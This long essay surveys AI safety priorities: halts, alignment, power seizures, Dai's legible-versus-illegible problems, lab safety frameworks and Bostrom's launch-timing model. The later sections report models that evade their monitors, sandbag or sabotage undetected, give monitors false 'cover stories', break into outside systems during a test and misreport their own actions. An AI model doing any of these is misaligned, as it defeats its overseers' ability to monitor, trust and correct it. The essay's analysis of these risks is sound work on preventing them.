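People could also lose control of the future to other people. In 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organization Forethought argued that a small group might become able to seize power with AI before AI could take over by itself. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and they can refuse, whereas AI systems doing their jobs might not. The head of a government or an AI company also starts with money, authority and legal access to the machines, so AI would have less to do to help that person seize power than to take over by itself.

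If such a group succeeded, it would decide what AI is aligned with, whether anyone halts development and whose philosophical views count. Safeguards therefore have to be ready before AI can help with a coup, which may be well before superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. Inspectors could also check whether someone has secretly trained a model to serve one person.

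People who put alignment first can reply that anyone plotting a coup needs AI that obeys them. If nobody has solved alignment, a group that takes over with superintelligence may soon lose control to it, so stopping the group would have changed little. This reply is good for superintelligence but weaker for less capable AI, which may obey well enough to run a coup years before anyone knows how to align superintelligence.

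### Tools for thinking and bargaining

In 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed speeding up the development of AI tools for forecasting, reasoning and reaching agreements. These tools are meant to help people solve other problems, and the argument for them is that leaders may soon have to make hard decisions very quickly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have taken 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Good tools might give leaders back some of that time. Software that checks a rival's data centre without revealing its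 secrets could also remove one of the main obstacles to a halt.

Companies may well build most of these tools anyway, because customers will pay for good forecasts and advice. Suppose a tool raises the chance of getting a decision right from 50% to 60%, and extra work now makes it available six months sooner. If the important decisions are spread evenly over five years, a tenth of them fall in those six months, so the average chance of getting one right rises by one percentage point. If half of them fall in those six months, because an intelligence explosion is under way, the average rises by five points. So it makes sense to choose tools that companies have little reason to build and that leaders will need at a particular moment. A tool for verifying treaties meets these criteria better than one for predicting sales.

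Leaders also have to use the tools. A minister who ignores human forecasters may ignore better AI forecasters too, so somebody has to introduce the tools into government well before the crisis.

### Philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, worries that AI will become very good at mathematics and programming long before it becomes wise. Companies can train a model to write code by checking whether the code runs, but conceptual work has no such check. An obedient AI might therefore give a government a persuasive but mistaken answer about which digital minds matter, or what to do with the galaxies, and the government might act on it in ways that can't be undone.

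Dai thinks people or AI must become competent at philosophy before anyone trusts AI with questions of this size, and that AI will need the same competence to do safety research. According to Forethought, which interviewed him on its podcast, one of the questions is whether people must first solve "metaphilosophy", which means understanding what philosophy is and how to tell good philosophy from bad. This would be hard, since philosophers have never agreed on an answer.

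In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. He accepts that the lack of checkable answers is the biggest part of the problem, but thinks it reasonably likely that AI can do good philosophy. Another critic worries that Dai has set himself an unsolvable task, and that people will use its difficulty to justify policies with very large downsides, such as pausing AI.

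Some people doubt that there is a right way to do philosophy. If there isn't one, the work could be more urgent, because a superintelligence would have no right method to discover, and people would have to decide which methods they endorse before handing the questions over. They might not notice a bad choice afterwards, because it is doubtful that anyone could tell whether an AI was better than humans at philosophy, as another Forethought podcast discussed. One possible test is to give an AI only older texts and see whether it finds arguments that philosophers later accepted. But philosophers follow fashions, so the test would be far from conclusive.

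Dai's argument is strongest for decisions that nobody can reverse. Suppose an AI has an independent 90% chance of answering each of ten big questions correctly. If people act permanently on all ten answers, the chance that they make no permanent mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they keep eight decisions reversible, the chance is 0.9², or 81%. Societies have managed for thousands of years without settled answers in philosophy, partly because later generations could change the laws. Keeping decisions reversible is probably easier than solving metaphilosophy, though some decisions, such as who gets to settle space, may be hard to keep open for long.

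### Five starting dates

The table compares the latest dates for starting work on each problem, using an invented timetable and invented lengths for the work. In this timetable, AI can help a small group seize power by the end of 2029 and can take over by itself by the end of 2031. A halt has to be in force by the end of 2030, a year before AI can take over. Negotiators need the tools when talks begin at the end of 2027, and governments start leaving permanent decisions to AI at the end of 2033.

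| What should come first | Prerequisite or enabling? | Latest start, at the end of the year | What would show the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Prerequisite for benefiting from superintelligence | 2031 − 5 = 2026 | People get most of the same benefits from narrower AI that they already know how to control |
| A halt | Prerequisite for alignment if the research would otherwise be late; enabling if not | 2030 − 3 = 2027 | Researchers can show in time that their methods will work on superintelligence |
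| Preventing a seizure of power | Prerequisite for decisions that need wide consent | 2029 − 1 = 2028 | Plotters still need thousands of willing people, or AI can take over by itself sooner |
| Tools for thinking and bargaining | Enabling | 2027 − 1 = 2026 | Groups with the tools decide no better, or companies would build them just as soon anyway |
| Philosophy | Prerequisite for leaving permanent decisions to AI | 2033 − 8 = 2025 | AI becomes good at philosophy without special effort, or people can postpone the permanent decisions |

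Work on philosophy is already late, even though it has the most distant deadline in the table. The seizure of power is the earliest danger, but work on preventing it can start last because the safeguards take only a year. If they took four years, as laws and inspections in several countries easily might, that work would already be a year late.

The dates also affect one another. The tools are urgent only because negotiators need them for the halt. A halt that delayed superintelligence by five years would move the latest start for alignment research to the end of 2031. But it would be rash to rely on that delay, because nobody has signed the treaty, and anyone who postponed the research in expectation of it would finish five years late if the halt fell through.

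### What experts put first

Surveys of experts help somewhat with these choices, although nobody seems to have asked directly which problem has to come first. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts from universities, companies and civil society to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant how likely the research was to reduce harm from AI significantly, and tractability meant how much progress $10 million could buy. The most promising areas in the survey involved early warning and monitoring, including tests of whether a model can deceive people or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and better ways to oversee AI agents.

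The researchers encouraged experts to rate only the areas they knew. If each expert rated 20, an area would have about ten ratings. With a typical spread of one point between experts, its average score would be uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, so small differences in rank mean little. The list also covered only technical research, which leaves out treaties and most safeguards against coups. An area can also score well on both scales even if work on it could wait ten years.

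A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), compared risks instead of research. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see how the others answered and can then revise their views. The experts judged each of the 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies take sensible, affordable precautions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists five that stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

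The result supports taking a seizure of power seriously, but doesn't rank it above losing control of AI. The figures may also be too high. If the 24 risks were independent and each had only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. Either the experts think the risks overlap heavily, or they find it hard to give a frightening event a small probability.

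### Problems that wait for each other

Several of the five problems depend on each other. Alignment researchers need the time that a halt would give them, but governments need research to justify a halt, enforce it and decide when to end it. Carlsmith worries most that a worldwide halt would concentrate power, because enforcing it might take one dominant country or a single international project. Yet people who want to design better limits on power also need the time a halt would provide. Philosophy is circular too, because people would like AI's help with it but need to be good at philosophy to judge that help.

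People can often break a circle with a rough solution to one of the problems, as with the provisional food safety rule. A test that catches only the crudest deception could still justify a short delay, which researchers could use to improve the test. Carlsmith prefers this kind of halt to a single long stop. His version has a safety standard for each new level of AI and a way for developers to meet it.

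Suppose success requires both a halt that holds and alignment research that finishes during it, and each currently has a 20% chance. One year of work on either raises its chance to 50%, and a second year raises it to 60%. Spending two years on one problem would make the overall chance of success 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, while spending one year on each would make it 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

The result changes if neither chance rises until a problem has had both years of work. Dividing the effort then leaves the overall chance at 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so it is better to finish one. Soares might say that alignment theory is like this. But draft treaties and imperfect tests can be useful long before they are complete, so most of the field has good reason to work on several problems at once. Many people in the field couldn't easily switch problems anyway, since few treaty lawyers, for example, could do useful laboratory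 work.

The AI Futures Project combines several of the five answers in one plan. In July 2026 it proposed slowing AI research to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo discussed how the plan would also spread AI's power widely and keep the process reversible. Even with this slowdown, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, so governments would have many other problems to deal with.

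A slowdown also doesn't have to wait for the ideal moment. One argument for delaying a pause is that it might do ten times as much good once AI is capable enough to help with the research. Dai questions the assumption that there can be only one pause, since an early one could set a precedent and set up the systems needed for later ones. He would end the first pause only when AI is aligned and competent at philosophy and strategy. That standard is so high that the first pause might also be the last, but inspectors could still learn how to do their job during a shorter one.

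Finding out what an AI system can do and what it is trying to do comes closest to a common starting point. Alignment researchers need this to know whether their methods work, and governments need it to decide when to stop development or let it restart. Inspectors could use similar methods to look for a model's secret loyalty to its maker. The 53 experts also rated similar work highly. But while companies can rely on tests that only their own staff understand, rival governments need tests that each side can run without giving away its secrets, and someone has to design those before negotiations begin.

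## Can solving one safety problem increase the danger from others?

Better tests of what an AI system is trying to do would help almost everyone who works on safety, but they could also make companies more willing to use the system. If a company is holding back a model because of one known fault, researchers who fix it also bring the release forward, which leaves less time to deal with any other dangers in the model.

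Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, built a general argument on this. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it. They probably won't deploy an AI, or let anyone else deploy it, while such a problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow deployment without solving it. Many problems lie somewhere in between.

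If leaders wait only until the problems they can see are solved, solving those problems sooner leaves researchers less time to work on the hidden ones. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems does little to reduce existential risk and may increase it. Soares made a similar complaint about research that makes AI more capable, but Dai's argument applies even to research that only makes AI safer.

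Work on hidden problems doesn't shorten the wait. It is also likely to be neglected, because researchers and funders often overlook the same problems as leaders. Dai thinks the most valuable work is making a hidden problem visible, which he considers almost as good as solving it.

His examples of visible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons or say they want humans to die out. He deliberately gave no examples of hidden ones in the essay, since most readers would either not understand them or deny that they were problems. After many requests, he published a separate list. One hidden problem he fears is that AI will give governments persuasive but mistaken answers to philosophical questions.

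### Two problems and one release date

Suppose a company will have a powerful new model ready at the end of 2028. The model has a visible problem, which researchers will solve by the end of 2030, and a hidden one, which they will solve by the end of 2029. If the company waits for a solution to the visible problem, it releases the model at the end of 2030, when both problems are solved. Now suppose an extra team helps solve the visible problem by the end of 2028. The company then releases the model immediately, a year before anyone solves the hidden problem.

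The extra team does this damage only because researchers solve the hidden problem between the two release dates. If they were going to solve it by 2028, the earlier release would be safe too. Solving the visible problem in 2027 instead of 2028 would also do no harm, because the company can't release a model it hasn't built.

Nobody knows such dates in advance, so it is better to use probabilities. Let h₁ be the chance that someone solves the hidden problem by the early release date and h₂ the chance that someone solves it by the late one. With the extra work, the company releases early, and the chance that both problems are solved in time is h₁. Without it, the company either waits for the late date or releases early with the visible problem unsolved. If w is the chance that it waits, the chance of solving both in time is w × h₂. The extra work therefore lowers the chance of solving both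 if

w × h₂ > h₁, which is the same as w > h₁/h₂.

With h₁ at 30% and h₂ at 50%, the extra work does harm if the chance that the company would wait is above 60%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the team instead spends its time explaining the hidden problem to leaders. It assumes that a company willing to wait for one problem would wait for both, and that somebody solves both in the end.

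| Chance that the company waits | Both solved in time, with extra work on the visible problem | With no extra work | If leaders come to see the hidden problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| 60% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 30% | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Solving the hidden problem by 2028 would give the same figures as the last column, because success would still depend on the company waiting for the visible problem to be solved. So in this example Dai is right that explaining a problem can be as good as solving it. But explaining it is no better than working on the visible problem if the company has only a 30% chance of waiting at all. The last column is optimistic, because a second problem might mean a much longer wait, and leaders could run out of patience.

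Once leaders understand a previously hidden problem, solving it brings the release of AI forward and leaves less time for the problems that are still hidden. Dai therefore thinks researchers should then move on to other problems, although institutions and habit tend to keep them working on the same ones. He also criticises MIRI for concentrating on a single danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. After a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no further reason to hold AI back, even if many other problems were unsolved.

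### Objections to the argument

The table counts only outcomes where both problems are solved, but solving just one can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a release is worth 100 units with both problems solved, 40 with only the visible one solved, and nothing otherwise. If the company has an 80% chance of waiting, the expected value with the extra work is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 units. Without it, the expected value is 0.8 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 56. The extra work is now slightly better, even though it lowers the chance of solving both problems from 40% to 30%. Dai is thinking of problems that could each ruin the future alone, so he would replace the 40 with a number much closer to zero.

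One reader distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. The usual answer is that the thing is still good and the bad response needs fixing. Dai replied that people who make AI more capable could use the same defense, since their work also does harm only if somebody deploys the AI carelessly or fails to secure it. The reader thought capability research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly.

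The same reader thought the greater danger was that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. Training a model on people's judgements makes its answers more acceptable to them, but it may also teach the model to hide whatever they would dislike.

Another reader objected that leaving many visible problems unsolved wouldn't delay deployment. Dai had felt bad on hearing that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, because he would have preferred a philosopher to work on hidden problems. The reader thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a mediocre "model spec", the document that describes how its AI should behave, so without Carlsmith dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and the document would be worse. In reply to a similar point, Dai said his argument could be limited to safety problems likely to hold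 back deployment. The narrower argument is easier to defend but covers much less of the field.

Visible problems can also be easier to solve, because researchers can reproduce them in a laboratory and test remedies. Solving them may also be a prerequisite for solving others. Dai expected Christiano to argue that people have to align today's models before they can learn to align much more capable ones. In the example, if the extra work on the visible problem also raised the chance of solving the hidden one by 2028 from 30% to 40%, that work would no longer do harm at an 80% chance of waiting. Dai would ask whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer to work on.

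Failed research on a visible problem may even lengthen the wait. One reader pointed out that if defences against misuse keep breaking when other researchers attack them, those failures support a more cautious policy.

A hidden problem may also turn out not to be a problem. One reader suspected that many of the problems on any list of neglected alignment problems would be neglected for good reason. The reader thought people could deal with most of the philosophical questions after building an AI that lets them correct it. But the reader admitted that somebody would have to decide how to correct the AI, and might replace right answers with wrong ones under public pressure.

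If the hidden problem has only a 20% chance of being real, the release has an 86% chance of going well with the extra work (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). Without it, the chance is at most 90%, even if the company is certain to wait. So the extra work does harm only if the company is more than about 96% likely to wait. But there may be many hidden problems. If there are ten independent candidates, each with a 20% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 89%.

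These details matter because people may act on the argument. One reader, who had spent time on the risk that AI will help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, said they cared slightly less about it after reading the essay. Caring less would be a mistake if companies don't wait.

### What company rules require

Several readers doubted that known safety problems keep AI systems from being deployed. One noted that in 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if somebody clearly showed them that it had a 20% chance of a catastrophic failure.

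But some AI companies have written rules that require safeguards before the next step. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and revised it in 2025. The revised version sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches "High", the company must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, but the company's leaders decide.

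The way the 2025 rules classify risks also fits Dai's argument closely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement are "tracked" categories, with established ways to assess them. Risks that are less well understood, or can't yet be tested for properly, are "research" categories. These include AI copying itself, getting around safety mechanisms, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, gives estimates of the risk from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the company was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Setting conditions only for risks that can be measured is reasonable, but it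 may lead a company to release a model because nobody knows how to test for its worst fault.

OpenAI has a lot of discretion even over the risks it tracks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that the rules don't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so are not "much of a commitment".

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework again, because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: isolation during research, alignment testing and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

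Anthropic, by contrast, said in August 2026 that no pause on its most capable models was necessary if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said the two companies had swapped their usual roles, while both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Do unsolved problems delay a release?

OpenAI's rules were tested that July, when AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

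Meanwhile, a different model, Astra, was doing unexpectedly well on hacking tests. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical but said the company judged the new safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later.

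The safeguards were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) guessed that computing for the break-in investigation cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI also restricted the release, at first giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It acknowledged that its safety checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

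A visible problem did hold back Astra, and solving it well enough allowed the release, as Dai's argument predicts. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, described another problem, which was that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag without being caught, and it could sometimes sabotage without being caught. OpenAI had noticed this problem and published it, so it wasn't hidden in Dai's sense. But sandbagging was one of the risks in the 2025 research categories, and OpenAI released the model while still investigating the problem.

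Work on the release also reduced other dangers. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. These results are good, but they are somewhat less reassuring because Astra is also better at controlling what it shows its monitors.

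Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent in finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it kept to what it was allowed to do and one of whether it reported its actions correctly. Dishonesty about its own actions is a subtler fault than helping with a cyberattack, but OpenAI had a test for it.

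Beaumont also reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. At the beginning of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its advanced training too.

These cases make it hard to argue that w is close to zero at the two leading companies, but they don't show that companies usually wait. The companies announced most of the pauses themselves, while under close scrutiny, and companies don't announce the times they didn't delay.

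They also suggest that the waits are short. In the example, the chance of solving the hidden problem rose by 20 percentage points in two years, or about 10 points a year. Astra's release came 27 days after the first warning, and at that rate the chance would rise by about 0.7 points in 27 days. Better safeguards that brought a release forward by that much would still be worth having if they reduced the danger from the visible problem by more than 0.7 points. Dai's argument matters much more if a visible problem would delay a model for years.

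### When the model stays inside the company

Such long waits may now be possible. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who know what a release would involve fear that executives will put profits first.

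An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow more time for security.

The staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would satisfy a rule about public release, but the company could still use them for research, including research on their successors. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." One of Dai's readers had argued that a catastrophe could begin during testing or even training, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

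What matters in the example is therefore when a model can first do serious harm, which may be well before its release. If a hidden problem could cause a disaster inside the company in 2028, postponing the public release until 2030 doesn't give anyone two more years to solve it. In that case, solving the visible problem sooner doesn't reduce the time available to solve the hidden one either. Rules that apply during development, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold, can delay when a model can first do such harm. OpenAI also now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them.

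But these tests may become less reliable. Mills was told that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a false "cover story" for their monitors. If so, some problems may become harder to detect as models improve, and a company could meet every condition it has set without being any safer.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that addresses this directly. All leading developers would stop at agreed levels of ability until they could show that their safeguards worked. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, the problem that didn't stop Astra. The plan is also meant to deal with competition, since a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI hasn't said where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

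### Protective technologies first

Dai's argument is partly about the order in which people solve problems. Bostrom had earlier applied the same concern to whole technologies in a 2002 paper that introduced the term "differential technological development", which Nielsen (2024) quotes at length in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, but that they could affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, this means promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

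Suppose terrorists will be able to make a new virus in 2035 and a vaccine will be ready in 2038, leaving people exposed for three years. A research programme would bring the vaccine forward by two years and the virus by one, because both depend on the same biology. People would then be exposed for two years instead of three. If the programme brought both forward equally, the exposure would still last three years but would start sooner. Bostrom considered it neutral for security when a development sped up both threat and defence equally, unless a responsible country made the development.

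Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which are useful even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. His bigger worry is that people often can't tell which technologies are protective. Fire-resistant building materials clearly are. A shield against nuclear missiles also looks protective, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to attack first. In 2002 Bostrom counted surveillance and even superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He later listed some forms of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) as dangerous, while other people see geoengineering as a defence against climate change. Nielsen has heard well-informed people disagree about whether connecting brains to computers is protective or dangerous, with each side calling its answer obvious.

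Solving one AI safety problem can increase the danger from others. A method that makes a model less likely to misbehave reduces the danger if the company would have released the model anyway. If the company would otherwise have waited, the same method may lead it to release the model and take a risk it would have avoided. Nobody can tell which will happen from the method alone, because it also depends on the company's rules, its rivals and which other problems are still unsolved.

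Nielsen recommends regularly reassessing such work, with independent judgements from people with different points of view. For AI, the judgement could change within months. OpenAI released Astra despite its poor monitorability, so better monitoring probably wouldn't have led to an earlier release. If developers adopt OpenAI's proposed check, better monitoring could let them build the next model sooner. Even then, monitoring research would have an advantage over most other work on visible problems, because people who can follow a model's reasoning are more likely to notice faults they didn't know to look for.

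## If advanced AI would solve other problems, should it come sooner?

Bostrom included superintelligence in his 2002 list of technologies worth promoting, and explained why in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence couldn't at least help people solve. He thought it could end disease, poverty and environmental destruction, and might let people live indefinitely. If so, building it safely would help solve almost every other problem, and each year of delay would prolong the harm those problems cause.

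Bostrom also thought it mattered which danger came first. Somebody will probably build superintelligence eventually, so humanity will have to face that risk anyway. But once superintelligence exists, it could protect people from other dangers, such as wars fought with advanced nanotechnology. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of ending in disaster and nanotechnology has a 10% chance. Humanity's chance of surviving is 80% if superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, but 72% (0.9 × 0.8) if nanotechnology comes first, because people then have to survive both. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

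However, if researchers used the extra years to halve the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the chance of surviving both dangers would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and going slowly would be slightly better.

### State risks and transition risks

A state risk lasts as long as the condition that causes it. For example, as long as countries keep nuclear weapons, there is some chance of nuclear war every year. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a "step risk", comes from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and preparation can lower it. Both kinds of risk apply to hikers who are sheltering under a crumbling cliff and have to ford a swollen river to get away. A rock may hit them at any moment while they wait, but the crossing gets safer as the water drops.

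Let x be the transition risk if people take the step now, and y the risk if they wait a year. Let s be the state risk during that year, and b the share of a good future's value that they lose by reaching it a year later. Taking the step now is worth 1 − x, and waiting is worth (1 − s)(1 − b)(1 − y). When s and b are small, waiting is better if roughly

x − y > (s + b)(1 − y).

If y is also small, 1 − y is close to 1. People should therefore keep waiting while each year of preparation lowers the transition risk by more than that year's state risk plus the benefits lost by waiting.

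Suppose the transition risk would fall from 10% to 9% in a year, and the state risk is 0.1% a year. The chance of success is 90% now and 0.999 × 0.91 = 90.9% after a year, so waiting is better if we ignore the benefits lost in the meantime. Those losses would have to equal about 1% of the good future's value to cancel the gain. If preparation has stalled and the transition risk stays at 10%, the chance of success after a year is 0.999 × 0.9 = 89.9%, so waiting makes success less likely.

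Looking just one year ahead can be a mistake, though. If nothing improves this year but a new method will cut the risk to 8% next year, waiting two years gives a 91.8% chance of success. If the risk keeps falling by a tenth of its level every year, the best plan is to wait 22 years, when the risk will be just under 1% and the chance of success about 97%.

The value of b depends on whose future counts. If humanity could flourish for a million years, a year's delay loses about a millionth of that. But someone who is 80 and ill may die during that year and miss the benefits entirely.

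### Bostrom's sum for people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates the best launch date for superintelligence considering only people alive today, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom had known for years that this view favours speed, a point made in *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the reading group's guide to his 2014 book. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without it.

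His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk of killing everyone below about 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

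People can also wait for safety to improve. In the simplest version with time in it, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (k + m₀),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and k is how fast the launch risk is falling. With m₀ at 2.5% (1 in 40), m₁ at 0.07% (1 in 1,400) and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the result is 19%. In the earlier example it was best to wait until the risk was 1%. The difference arises because an individual's chance of dying each year is 25 times the 0.1% chance of everyone dying.

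The table shows how long to wait in this version. The columns give the risk if people launched today.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| By 1% of its level | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| By 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
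| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom printed 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake.)

Waits are short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting longer gains little, and when it improves very fast, because the work is soon done. Waits are longest when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate.

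These answers depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's simple model gives people 40 more years on average by assuming that 2.5% of them die every year from the start. But most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their deaths are decades away. He writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. At that rate, the best time to launch is when the risk is 6%, and someone facing a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, so 11 years is a little too long. Still, for a wait of a few years, the simple model predicts about three times as many deaths as there would be.

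### Discounting, pauses and tests

Bostrom then adds complications such as discounting, which gives later years less weight just because they are later. At 3% a year, centuries of extra life count for much less, so there is less reason to risk launching early. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% of its level each year, discounting changes the best plan from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life today, launching now is best again, because people who discount the future also want the better life sooner.

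People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. Few would accept a coin toss between dying now and doubling the time they have left. If launching advanced AI today had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that risk fell by a tenth each year, then with a modest allowance for this preference it would be best to wait 8.4 years, when the risk would be 21%.

Like Christiano, Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once powerful AI exists. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25% a year for a year, and 5% a year or less after that. The best pause before launching is often 3.6 months or 1.3 years. Bostrom assumes that progress slows at exactly those points, so his finding that pauses should be short comes largely from that assumption. After a 1.3-year pause, a risk that started at 50% would still be about 26%.

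If people could also choose how fast to reach that stage, they should often hurry. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one scenario, where powerful AI is ten years away and the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately, then pause for 1.3 years.

Testing allows a system to be launched sooner if it passes and later if it fails, rather than on a fixed date. Bostrom's hypothetical tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. Even so, they improve the expected result in all eight of his scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%.

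He says that none of this is enough to support a particular policy, because nobody can simply choose when advanced AI arrives. A pause might come too early and make people less willing to accept a later one. It might exempt the military, or drive the work to less scrupulous developers. He is more favourable to a leading company using up its lead to work on safety, but that lead is currently only a few months.

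In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the developers who worry most about catastrophe, and about a rival's weaker safeguards, have the strongest reason to race. A single planner acting for everybody would set the threshold for deployment without that pressure. Bostrom's best launch dates are the ones such a planner would choose, so competing companies may launch well before them.

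### Objections to the surgery comparison

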